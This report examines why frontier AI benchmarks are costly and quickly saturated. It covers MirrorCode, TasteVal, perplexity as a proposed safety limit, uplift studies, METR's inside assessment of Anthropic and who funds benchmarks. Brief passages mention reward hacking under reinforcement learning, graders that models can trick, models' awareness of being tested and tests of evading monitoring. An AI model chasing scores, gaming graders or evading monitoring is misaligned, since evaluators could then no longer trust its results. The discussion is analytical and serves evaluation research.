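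Running MirrorCode is expensive too. One attempt at one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days. For the leaderboard, each model makes three attempts at each of 30 tasks. Testing one model would cost about $23,000 if all 90 attempts cost as much as the gotree run, and $234,000 if they cost $2,600 each. Epoch AI now limits each attempt to seven days, which keeps the test practical but would have cut off the 19-day run.

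### Why more money would only partly help

More money would have helped MirrorCode. Adamczewski had some help but was the project's main experienced engineer, and he thinks three engineers would have made the work much faster. Different people can also write or attempt different tasks at the same time, so 100 suitable experts could in theory complete the 3,200 hours of timing in one week.

But it's hard to find 100 suitable experts. By one METR researcher's account, collecting human completion times for METR's earlier tasks took several researcher-years. Kwa and colleagues still had to estimate the times for 21 tasks themselves.

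The choice of expert also affects the result. On a few problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Higher pay doesn't settle which group's time is the right comparison for a model.

A single long attempt can't be split among more people without changing the task. A 1,000-hour task takes one person 25 weeks at 40 hours a week. If models' time horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimates, they would be about two and a half times as long by the end of the attempt.

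Building time also uses up the useful life of a benchmark. Suppose a team starts writing tasks that are four times as long as the best model's time horizon. After two doublings, or 262 days, the best model should solve about half of them. If the benchmark takes six months to build, that is only about 80 days after release. To get 18 months after release instead, the team would have to start with tasks almost 50 times as long as the best model's horizon. If that horizon is 16 hours, each task would take a person about 19 weeks and would be extremely hard to write and time.

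TasteVal avoids part of this problem because its scores can rise far above the human level. The best model had already beaten the experts when the benchmark came out. On average, it reached the same result as the best expert on each task in less than half the computing time, though the margin of error is wide. Researchers can still use TasteVal to compare stronger models, but it can no longer show that the best ones are worse than people at this kind of research.

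### Can good tests still be cheap?

Burnham thinks the pessimism about benchmarks has gone too far. If someone spends half a day trying to get an AI system to do a useful task and it still fails, that failure is material for a benchmark. Burnham recommends releasing a small, hard sample early and stopping if models pass it, instead of working in private for months. This would waste less money when AI progress is faster than expected.

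At a staff retreat, Epoch AI's team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labeled them, and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part was first used. The best models scored around 40%. Epoch AI says that one person can still make an interesting benchmark of this kind in a week, at least when the tasks involve images, but accepts that most other new kinds of test take more time and money.

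Even for long tasks, formatting and testing may take more effort than devising the task itself. An outside contributor who made a 20-hour task for METR recalled that creating it took less than 20 hours. Most of the effort went into putting it in METR's format and finding and managing a person to test it.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of benchmark. The IKEA test shows that models have a weakness, and Epoch AI's lack of a strong human baseline hardly matters for that purpose. A lab that wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs much more, including good human comparisons, a known link to harm and protection against cheating. Those parts cost the most, and the lab still needs them even if someone has a clever idea for a task.

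Burnham and Adamczewski also argue that rising costs are acceptable because better information about AI is becoming more valuable. Burnham suggests measuring benchmark spending as a share of AI companies' revenue. A million dollars is 0.01% of $10 billion, so the cost looks small to a leading lab even if it is prohibitive for a university group.

They add that a benchmark is useful even if models pass it on the day of release, because people then know that models can do its tasks. Such a benchmark helps track progress, but it can't rule out a danger.

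### Tests written by AI

AI already helps with parts of building a benchmark. Adamczewski's best guess is that it doubles the speed, though he notes that people are bad at estimating this. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code for Epoch AI's chess-puzzle benchmark, while Burnham judged the puzzles and asked for changes. Adamczewski and Burnham both say that models are still poor at choosing good tasks, which fits METR's low ratings of evaluations designed by AI. However, Adamczewski found that newer models made better suggestions.

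AI can write short questions in large numbers. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They kept 14,893 after automatic checks for problems such as ambiguity and wrong answers. Rejection rates for the six main question-writing models ranged from 3.5% to 14.1%. Models' skill at answering questions correlated only moderately (0.37) with their skill at writing them.

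Models that wrote more faulty questions also tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones. Zheng and colleagues suspect many of the tests looked hard because their questions were flawed. Their explanation is plausible given the problems with SWE-bench, but the correlation of −0.62 comes from only six models and isn't statistically significant. The questions were also much simpler than the long tasks that are now scarce.

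Building a whole benchmark has proved harder. In *Agentic IT*, a study for the research firm AIMultiple, Kalelioğlu (2026) asked 16 models to build two benchmarks each, one on database queries and one on using software tools. The models had to write at least 24 test cases and a grader, then run other models on them. Each benchmark cost about $0.25 to $25, excluding the cost of running the tested models.

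None of the 32 benchmarks came with evidence that its grader gave about zero to blank answers and full marks to correct ones. The strongest model scored above 60% on 30 of them, so they were easier than Kalelioğlu wanted. The instructions had not mentioned the grader checks or the target difficulty. When a pilot version of the instructions named the checks, the model carried them out, so better instructions may fix some of the problems. The two main AI judges disagreed on 195 of 672 grading decisions, so small differences between the models' results mean little.

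Using AI to select hard tasks can also bias a test. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of 801 image-generation tasks, used an automated agent to write tasks and five leading image models to filter out easy ones. The paper warns that this may lower those five models' scores relative to others, because the filter favors tasks that at least some of the five fail. Using models from several companies reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

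Even if AI could reliably write benchmark tasks, human comparisons would still take about as long. TasteVal's tasks took 240 hours to design and implement, and experts' attempts at them took up to about 1,840 hours. Halving the design and implementation time would save 120 hours, or about 6% of the total.

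## What can measure models that pass the old tests?

Most of the reasoning benchmarks that models have now saturated used text-only tasks that a program could grade and a human expert could do in a few hours. In May 2026 Epoch AI called this recipe obsolete and advised benchmark makers to give up at least one part of it. They can add pictures, make the tasks much longer, accept work that is hard to grade, or set problems beyond any human expert. All of these options take more time and money.

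Models can also be measured without a set of tasks, for example by how well they predict text, how much faster people work with them, or what outsiders find when a lab gives them access. Much of this evidence is good for tracking progress, but very little of it can put an upper bound on what a model can do, which a lab needs to rule out a danger.

### Tests with pictures

Visual tests are the cheapest replacement because they can otherwise be built like the old tests. Epoch AI's impression is that models reason less well about images and space than about text, though they are improving quickly. On its IKEA test, the best models found the right step in the manual for about 40% of the parts. People seem to need well under half an hour to complete it.

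This source of headroom may not last. In May, Epoch AI named ARC-AGI and other video-game tests as further examples. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer through its screen, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The times come from simulations.

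A low score on a visual test shows a limit only on tasks that require sight. A model that can't match a screw to a drawing might be a poor guide to assembling laboratory equipment from photographs, but it could still write a working cyberattack. Trick questions have the same limitation. Some models advise walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned, which shows that they are fallible, but Epoch AI suspects that such mistakes matter little in practice because a model would often catch them during a larger task.

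### Long games and projects

One older way to make a test long was to fill the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, and ask the model to keep track of everything. Tests of this kind may be nearly saturated. On GraphWalks, one such test, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

Epoch AI is more interested in games, especially card games such as Magic: The Gathering, which demand a lot of strategy and little vision. It would have a model play many games in a row, because that is how people get good at a game, and test whether the model learns from its losses. Epoch AI thinks the existing evidence suggests that models don't, but calls that evidence patchy.

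Measuring this takes many games. Suppose a model wins 40% of its first 50 games and 44% of its last 50. The standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the improvement could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 4 points, testers would need nearly 2,400 games at each end of the series.

Long software projects still leave models some room to improve. Epoch AI suggests asking models to write a C compiler as reliable and efficient as those in common use. But the most precisely specified projects also suit models best, since a model can keep testing and improving its work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves long technical tasks, MindStudio reports scores of 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Two more gains the size of the one from Sol to Astra would bring the score close to 100%.

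Long projects are the most useful of the new kinds of benchmark for setting upper bounds on what models can do. Running a research program or a large cyberattack without human help takes sustained work, so a model that reliably loses track of a project after a day's worth of work probably can't do either. But few people will pay experts to spend weeks on a task just to find out how long it takes, which is the problem MirrorCode ran into.

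### Work that people judge

Much valuable work has no answer key. One Epoch AI researcher tried to get models to do parts of his own job, including rebuilding the interactive website of a complex economic model and turning a dataset into a publishable article. CRUX, a collaboration of researchers, runs evaluations in real settings where nobody can define success neatly or grade it automatically, and collects one-off experiments like the Epoch researcher's. In a similar exercise for its November time-horizon update, METR's staff rated evaluations that models had designed.

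Finding qualified judges is usually the expensive part. Epoch AI suggests borrowing them from fields where people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria the competition had refined over decades for students. A model could also try to win a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference, publish in a law review, or enter a short-story contest.

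This is a good idea, but the results can be late or misleading. The Olympiad is held once a year, and a journal can take months to reach a decision, by which time the lab may have released another model. If a lab enters stories in 100 contests and each has a 2% chance of winning, the lab has an 87% chance of winning at least one. A report of that win means little unless it also mentions the other 99 entries.

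Failure is hard to interpret too. A rejected paper may be bad, or the reviewers may not have liked the topic. And a model could be far from winning a research award but still able to help a novice do something dangerous.

### Problems without a known answer

For *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI collects mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. This is possible when the task is to find something with a certain property, since checking a candidate can be easy even if nobody knows how to find one that works. Models can't have memorized the answers, because nobody has found them yet. The percentage score means less than usual, but each solution is a new mathematical result.

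OpenAI has used open problems in this way for more than a year. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that when the company upgraded to a stronger model, groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. This is good evidence of what the new model could do, but it also shows a weakness of this type of test. When a model solves none of the problems, the test can't show whether it is far from solving any or only one upgrade away.

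A model's failure to solve open problems therefore rules out very little, especially since most of the acts that worry people are much easier than solving a problem that mathematicians couldn't.

Optimization problems solve part of this, because even weak attempts get a score and there is usually no natural maximum. In PostTrainBench, a model has to improve another AI model through further training. In ALE-bench, it has to write programs that solve problems with many constraints, and in AlgoTune, faster versions of numerical programs. PostTrainBench has a reference score of 51.1%, but Epoch AI points out that models could score higher. These tests can separate strong models for longer than a test with an answer key. A lab would still have to decide what score counts as dangerous.

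### Combined indices

An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale by combining their scores on many benchmarks. It can compare a model tested only on old benchmarks with one tested only on new ones, as long as other models were tested on both. This makes the index cheap and quick to produce, and anyone can recalculate it when the scores are public.

An index can't distinguish well between models that are far above its hardest benchmarks, though. In the formula for the Epoch index, with a sharpness of 1, a model five units above a test's difficulty scores 99.3%. If 2% of the questions have a wrong answer in the key and the index doesn't correct for this, that model will appear to be about 3.6 units above the test, and a model ten units above will appear to be 3.9 units above.

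Anthropic ran into this problem with AECI, its own version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's account of its Claude Mythos Preview model, notes that most benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made its score less certain. The result also depended on which benchmarks were included, and Anthropic's internal data had few models and benchmarks in common with the public data. An index reduces the effect of a single bad benchmark, but someone still has to build benchmarks that are hard enough for new models.

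### Perplexity

Pachocki proposes measuring models by perplexity, which requires no tasks. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it did not see in training. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability.

Suppose a passage continues with three particular tokens, and the model had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss, is the average of the negative logarithms:

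(ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 8) / 3 = 1.39

The perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. On average, the model did as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI's main test text is its own internal code. On it, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that produced the burst of mathematical results about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematical model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, where the probability would be about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

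Perplexity is appealing because it has stayed in use while benchmarks came and went. Measuring it adds almost no expense, since labs already track it during training, and it gives a result before anyone has thought of a test for a model's new abilities. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. In the same month, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, as UA.News reports in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

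Comparing labs by log-perplexity is hard because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage of 100 characters equally well, with a total loss of 20. A model that splits the passage into 25 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.8, and one that splits it into 20 tokens has 1.0. Dividing by the length of the text instead would remove this difference, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests something of this kind. Microsoft could report a comparable figure for its MAI-2 Base, 0.819, only because it uses OpenAI's way of splitting text and had access to OpenAI's test data. Mowshowitz, following Suleyman, says in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this figure is in the range of the GPT-5.6 Sol base model.

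Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either. It can't be 0, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the minimum, even if each small gain then brings a larger jump in ability.

### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve along with a response. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it.

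The main objection is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code, solve scientific problems and reason at length. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | AECI score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
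| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on the index but hardly at all in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but scored 130 and 140 on the index. Mowshowitz had already noticed that the loss of OpenAI's models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models became far more useful.

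Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss would be easy to game. It would reverse the usual incentive, since a lab that wanted to keep going would benefit from a worse score. For example, if the test text were code, a lab could leave similar code out of the first stage of training and teach the model to program later.

Finally, a limit might push labs toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with larger pretraining showed less misaligned behavior, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that this is hard to interpret because the models have also become more aware of being tested. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that labs could also get around a limit by using the waiting time to find better training methods.

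The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had already listed as a weakness that perplexity leaves out later training, and had asked for other measurements alongside it. Kaplan's preferred set includes capability indices, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the labs. Combining loss with a capability index seems sensible, because loss doesn't depend on a supply of benchmark questions and an index includes the effects of later training.

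Neither measure gives an upper bound on a particular danger. Pachocki acknowledges that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A lab that trains a model to a loss of 0.75 can't infer from that number whether the model could design a pathogen, only that it predicts text better than the lab's previous model.

### Uplift studies

Uplift studies compare how people perform with and without AI help. They measure the real concern more directly than a model's own score does, because many thresholds are about what a person could do with the model. They also detect problems that a benchmark misses, such as users who trust a wrong answer or don't know what to ask.

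In 2025, METR published a randomized trial in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of the time. Afterward, they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Much better tools have since replaced those, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest, but the programmers' misjudgment is a reason to run experiments instead of relying on users' estimates.

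An uplift study has to be large to rule out a danger. Suppose 25 novices attempt a laboratory task without AI and 2 succeed, while 4 of another 25 succeed with it. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −10 to 26 points. This result neither shows that AI helps nor rules out a large effect. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 4 to 12 points, but the organizers would need 800 novices and enough laboratory space for them. These studies also take so long that stronger models come out before the results do, as Anthropic found with its own laboratory trial.

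Work records are a cheaper source of evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Writing about that report, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be and that code hasn't become wordier. Others at METR disagree with the modeling assumptions and the conclusion. It's hard to settle who is right without a comparison group.

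### Asking experts

Surveys are the fastest and cheapest of these methods, which is probably why labs use them. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double the figure they gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

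METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People answered with little effort, and even accurate answers could be a poor measure of the pace of progress, because a company doesn't speed up by the same factor as its employees. If staff become 12 times as fast at half of the work and no faster at the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the company goes only 1.8 times as fast.

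METR had also criticized Anthropic's earlier survey of 16 researchers, partly because METR's previous research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should survey staff, managers and leaders, ideally in a standard way across companies, and give most weight to employees known to understand the question in detail. Using a third party would help with wording and conflicts of interest, but it wouldn't make people better at estimating their own speed.

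Surveys may be more useful for deciding which tests to build. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, how particular test results would change their forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median forecast for the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress would be 20.5%, and the superforecasters' would be 18%. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would barely change their forecasts, because many already expected models to saturate it by 2027. Asking this before building a benchmark takes very little effort and could save a team from spending a year on a result that won't change anyone's mind.

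### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough alternative to testing a model from outside is to study its use inside the lab. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That is about 1,100 hours, a third of the 3,200 hours it would take to time two people on each of 50 long tasks. The 1,100 hours don't include the time Anthropic's staff spent collecting data and meeting frequently with METR.

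METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI scores, which METR estimates have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and inside access didn't remove that limitation.

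Access did let METR learn other things that a benchmark run from outside couldn't have shown. METR could include models that Anthropic had not released, which is why its estimate is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5. It could also look into what caused the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far.

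In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. That may be so, but METR also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

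Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them because he said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason has some merit, since a report meant to reduce a risk shouldn't add to it. But only Anthropic and METR can judge how many of the redactions that reason justifies.

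An inside assessment can sometimes support a claim that risk is low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)*, published on the same day, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out almost four months after July 15, nearly long enough for time horizons to double at the rate METR has measured.

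Continuous access could shorten this delay. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that, under a separate arrangement, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't see customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, needs approval to publish.

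### Choosing among the measures

The table compares the methods on the points that matter most for a safety decision. The cost and speed entries are rough, and several depend on how carefully people do the work.

| Measure | Cost | Speed | Who can check it | Can it give an upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual tests | Low; one person can build a simple one in a week | Fast | Anyone who can run the model | Only for acts that require sight |
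| Long projects | High, especially with human times | Months to build, days or weeks to run | Outsiders, if the tasks are public | Yes, if the dangerous act takes sustained work |
| Work that people judge | Low if the judges already exist | Weeks to a year | The judges and anyone who can read the work | Rarely, because rejection has many causes |
| Unsolved and open-ended problems | High to devise, low to grade | Fast once built | Anyone with the grading program | Rarely, because most dangerous acts are easier |
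| Combined index | Very low once scores exist | Immediate | Anyone, if the scores are public | Only as far as its hardest benchmarks reach |
| Perplexity | Very low for the lab | During training | People with the base model and the test text | No |
| Uplift study | High | Weeks to many months | Outsiders can repeat it on a released model | Yes, if it is large and the participants resemble likely users |
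| Staff survey | Very low | Days | Usually only the lab | Weak evidence at best |
| Inside assessment | About half a person-year for METR's | About three months | The assessors; redactions limit everyone else | Sometimes, for the models they examined |

Long projects, large uplift studies and inside assessments are the best candidates for ruling out a danger, but all three are slow. A lab could use quicker measures to decide when to start them. For example, it could start an uplift study after a jump in an index or an unexpected drop in loss during training, before the model is ready for release. This works only if someone has already written the tasks, recruited the participants or agreed on the terms of access. Otherwise, the lab will probably get its answer after the release.

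## Who builds and pays for benchmarks now?

Researchers at Princeton built SWE-bench, a programming test based on real bug reports. The venture capital firm a16z later funded three of them through its grants for open-source AI projects. OpenAI brought in engineers to check the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, and Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, built SWE-bench Pro.

A benchmark's independence depends not only on who paid for it, but also on who owns the questions, who can see the answers, who runs the test and who approves the results for publication. A benchmark can be independent of a lab in some of these ways and not in others.

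### AI labs

Labs build many tests themselves. OpenAI's public tests include BrowseComp, which measures how well models find obscure facts online, and GDPval, which covers professional work from 44 occupations. Its private tests include most of the biology tests it used for GPT-6 Astra. A lab can test a model long before release and can use material too dangerous to publish, but outsiders usually can't check the results.

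Labs also pay outside organizations for benchmarks and evaluations. In July 2024, Anthropic invited other organizations to propose evaluations for it to fund, and gave priority to tests that would help it decide when a model needed stronger safeguards. Epoch AI's *Funders* page, which covers the nonprofit's donors and clients, lists a small pilot for a new benchmark with Anthropic in 2024, model evaluations for xAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, and three projects for OpenAI. Epoch AI says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable before it accepts such work.

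In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would be its first "embedded" evaluator, working inside the company. Stanciuc (*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for this work, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that one contract is unlikely to make it dependent on Anthropic, but the same contract could provide most of a small evaluator's income.

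### Data companies and investors

Scale AI also built Humanity's Last Exam, with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In 2024 they offered $500,000 in prizes to people who wrote good questions. That is $200 for each of the 2,500 questions in the final set, close to GPQA's cost of $220 per question. The test has lasted fairly well, with a best score of 65.0% in September 2026. Scale is no longer a neutral supplier, because Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of it in 2025.

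In February 2026 Snorkel AI, another data company, committed $3 million to open benchmarks, with support from Hugging Face and five other partners. By July it had received hundreds of applications (Snorkel AI, 2026). Open Source For You's *Snorkel AI Unveils First US$3M Open Benchmarks Grant Cohort* (2026) lists OSWorld 2.0, Frontier-Bench and SlopCode Bench among the first projects. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in September, so that benchmark still has some headroom.

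On October 7, Snorkel AI raised its commitment to $30 million. According to its *Open Benchmarks Grants* page, it has more than 25 benchmarks funded or in development at a dozen institutions. The program accepts applications at any time. Snorkel is seeking benchmarks on topics including alignment, cybersecurity and human uplift, so the program could produce tests relevant to safety decisions. Snorkel also offers to look for weaknesses in other people's benchmarks, such as leaked answers and graders that models can trick, and reports what it finds to the benchmark's makers first.

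Each grant from the $30 million consists of work by experts in Snorkel's network, help from its researchers and engineers, and computing from its partners, rather than simply cash. Open Source For You describes the original $3 million as an estimated value, so the grants' worth depends partly on how Snorkel and its partners price their own services. This help can still be very useful, because expert time is the most expensive part of many benchmarks. Snorkel also has a commercial interest in the results, because a benchmark that exposes a weakness in leading models could create demand for the data Snorkel sells to fix it.

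Investors have funded both open-source projects and companies that run tests. a16z invested in Vals AI, which runs the GPQA Diamond leaderboard, and argues that AI buyers need an independent scorekeeper. It praises Vals AI for replacing saturated tests. In May, for instance, Vals AI replaced a finance benchmark called CorpFin with one on building Excel models, because CorpFin no longer separated the leading models well enough.

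a16z compares this role to that of the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P. The comparison is less reassuring than a16z intends. Companies that issue bonds pay these agencies to rate them, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. a16z has its own conflict of interest too, since it owns shares in AI developers, including OpenAI.

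### Philanthropy

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for benchmarks that test agents on consequential real-world tasks. By July 2024 it had made $25 million in grants. Anyone could apply, including individuals, and a company could get money for a specific project. Open Philanthropy expected each grant to be between $300,000 and $3 million, spread over six months to two years, and to include the cost of running the models.

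The call did not cover tests of a model's values, tests of whether it refuses harmful requests, or randomized trials with human users. Open Philanthropy considered whether benchmarks for powerful agents might speed up the development of dangerous AI. It decided this risk was real but smaller than the benefits.

Open Philanthropy reports that the UK and US AI safety institutes ran two of the grant-funded tests, Cybench and LAB-Bench, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models were released. Both tests soon had less room to measure further progress. By early 2025, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten humans in two of the five categories of LAB-Bench, which covers biology research. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench's hacking challenges. Even a good Cybench score was limited evidence about safety, because the test measures skills that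 a serious attack would build on but does not directly test whether a model can find important unknown flaws.

Open Philanthropy's second call, in early 2025, put more weight on catastrophic risks. It also offered money for research on how to run and interpret evaluations, and for ways to give outside testers better access to models. The call closed on April 14, and Open Philanthropy told later applicants to use its general program on AI governance and policy.

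Coefficient Giving also funds organizations that build benchmarks as part of their work. It gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, by far its largest grant to the group. Its grants to Epoch AI since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, or roughly 96% of the donations that Epoch AI lists with an amount. The list leaves out donations below $70,000 and doesn't show how much Epoch AI earns from contracts, so the share of its total income is lower. Epoch AI would still have trouble replacing this donor.

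Smaller grants have supported individual benchmarks. The Laude Institute, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, announced its first 15 "Slingshots" grants in November 2025. Many went to evaluation projects, including Terminal-Bench and ARC-AGI. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI, has also received a grant from a16z. In January 2025, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who once worked at OpenAI, gave Epoch AI $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark.

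### Governments

Governments mostly run tests or buy advice. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models and created Inspect, free software that other groups use to run evaluations. It also helps fund METR. The European Commission's AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems, and it consulted Epoch AI in 2026. The US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, has tested models before release.

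The UK has also paid for new benchmarks, but mainly to help industry. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* competition opened in April 2026 with at least £4.5 million for tests in health and life sciences and in advanced materials. Each project had to cost between £500,000 and £750,000, last 6 to 12 months and start by September 1. The £4.5 million would cover the full cost of only six projects of the largest size, but it could support more because businesses had to pay at least 30% of their own costs. Innovate UK warned applicants that their chance of success might be about 10%.

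The program's conditions reflect its commercial focus. Universities could take part but not lead a project, every team needed a small or medium-sized business, and applicants had to describe their market and customers. Each team must publish a benchmark that anyone can run, along with its data, and produce a larger dataset that it can license to industry. Publishing the benchmark and its data lets outsiders check for mistakes but raises the risk of contamination. None of the program's priorities concerns dangerous abilities, although a good test of drug discovery might be relevant to biological risk.

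### Comparing the sums

The amounts below are not directly comparable, because some pay for a single benchmark and others for a whole organization:

| Funder | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's donors | $71 million in commitments | Six months to August 2026 | All of METR's work |
| Snorkel AI and partners | $30 million, including services | Announced October 2026 | Open benchmarks |
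| Open Philanthropy | $25 million | By July 2024 | Benchmarks for agents |
| Coefficient Giving | $22.7 million | October 2026 | General support for Epoch AI |
| Innovate UK | At least £4.5 million | 2026 | Benchmarks and datasets for industry |
| Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | $500,000 in prizes | 2024 | Questions for Humanity's Last Exam |

Adding these amounts up would count some money twice. For example, METR paid Epoch AI to help build MirrorCode, so the same money can appear both as a donation to METR and as income for Epoch AI. The amounts also leave out the labs' spending on their own tests, which could well be larger than any of them.

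### FrontierMath: who paid, and who saw the answers?

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems, and the best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

In January 2025, an Epoch AI contractor posted an objection titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. The contractor believed that most contributors had thought the problems and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. According to The Decoder, the post said that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems did not know about OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, but nobody had told them that an AI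 company would see the problems.

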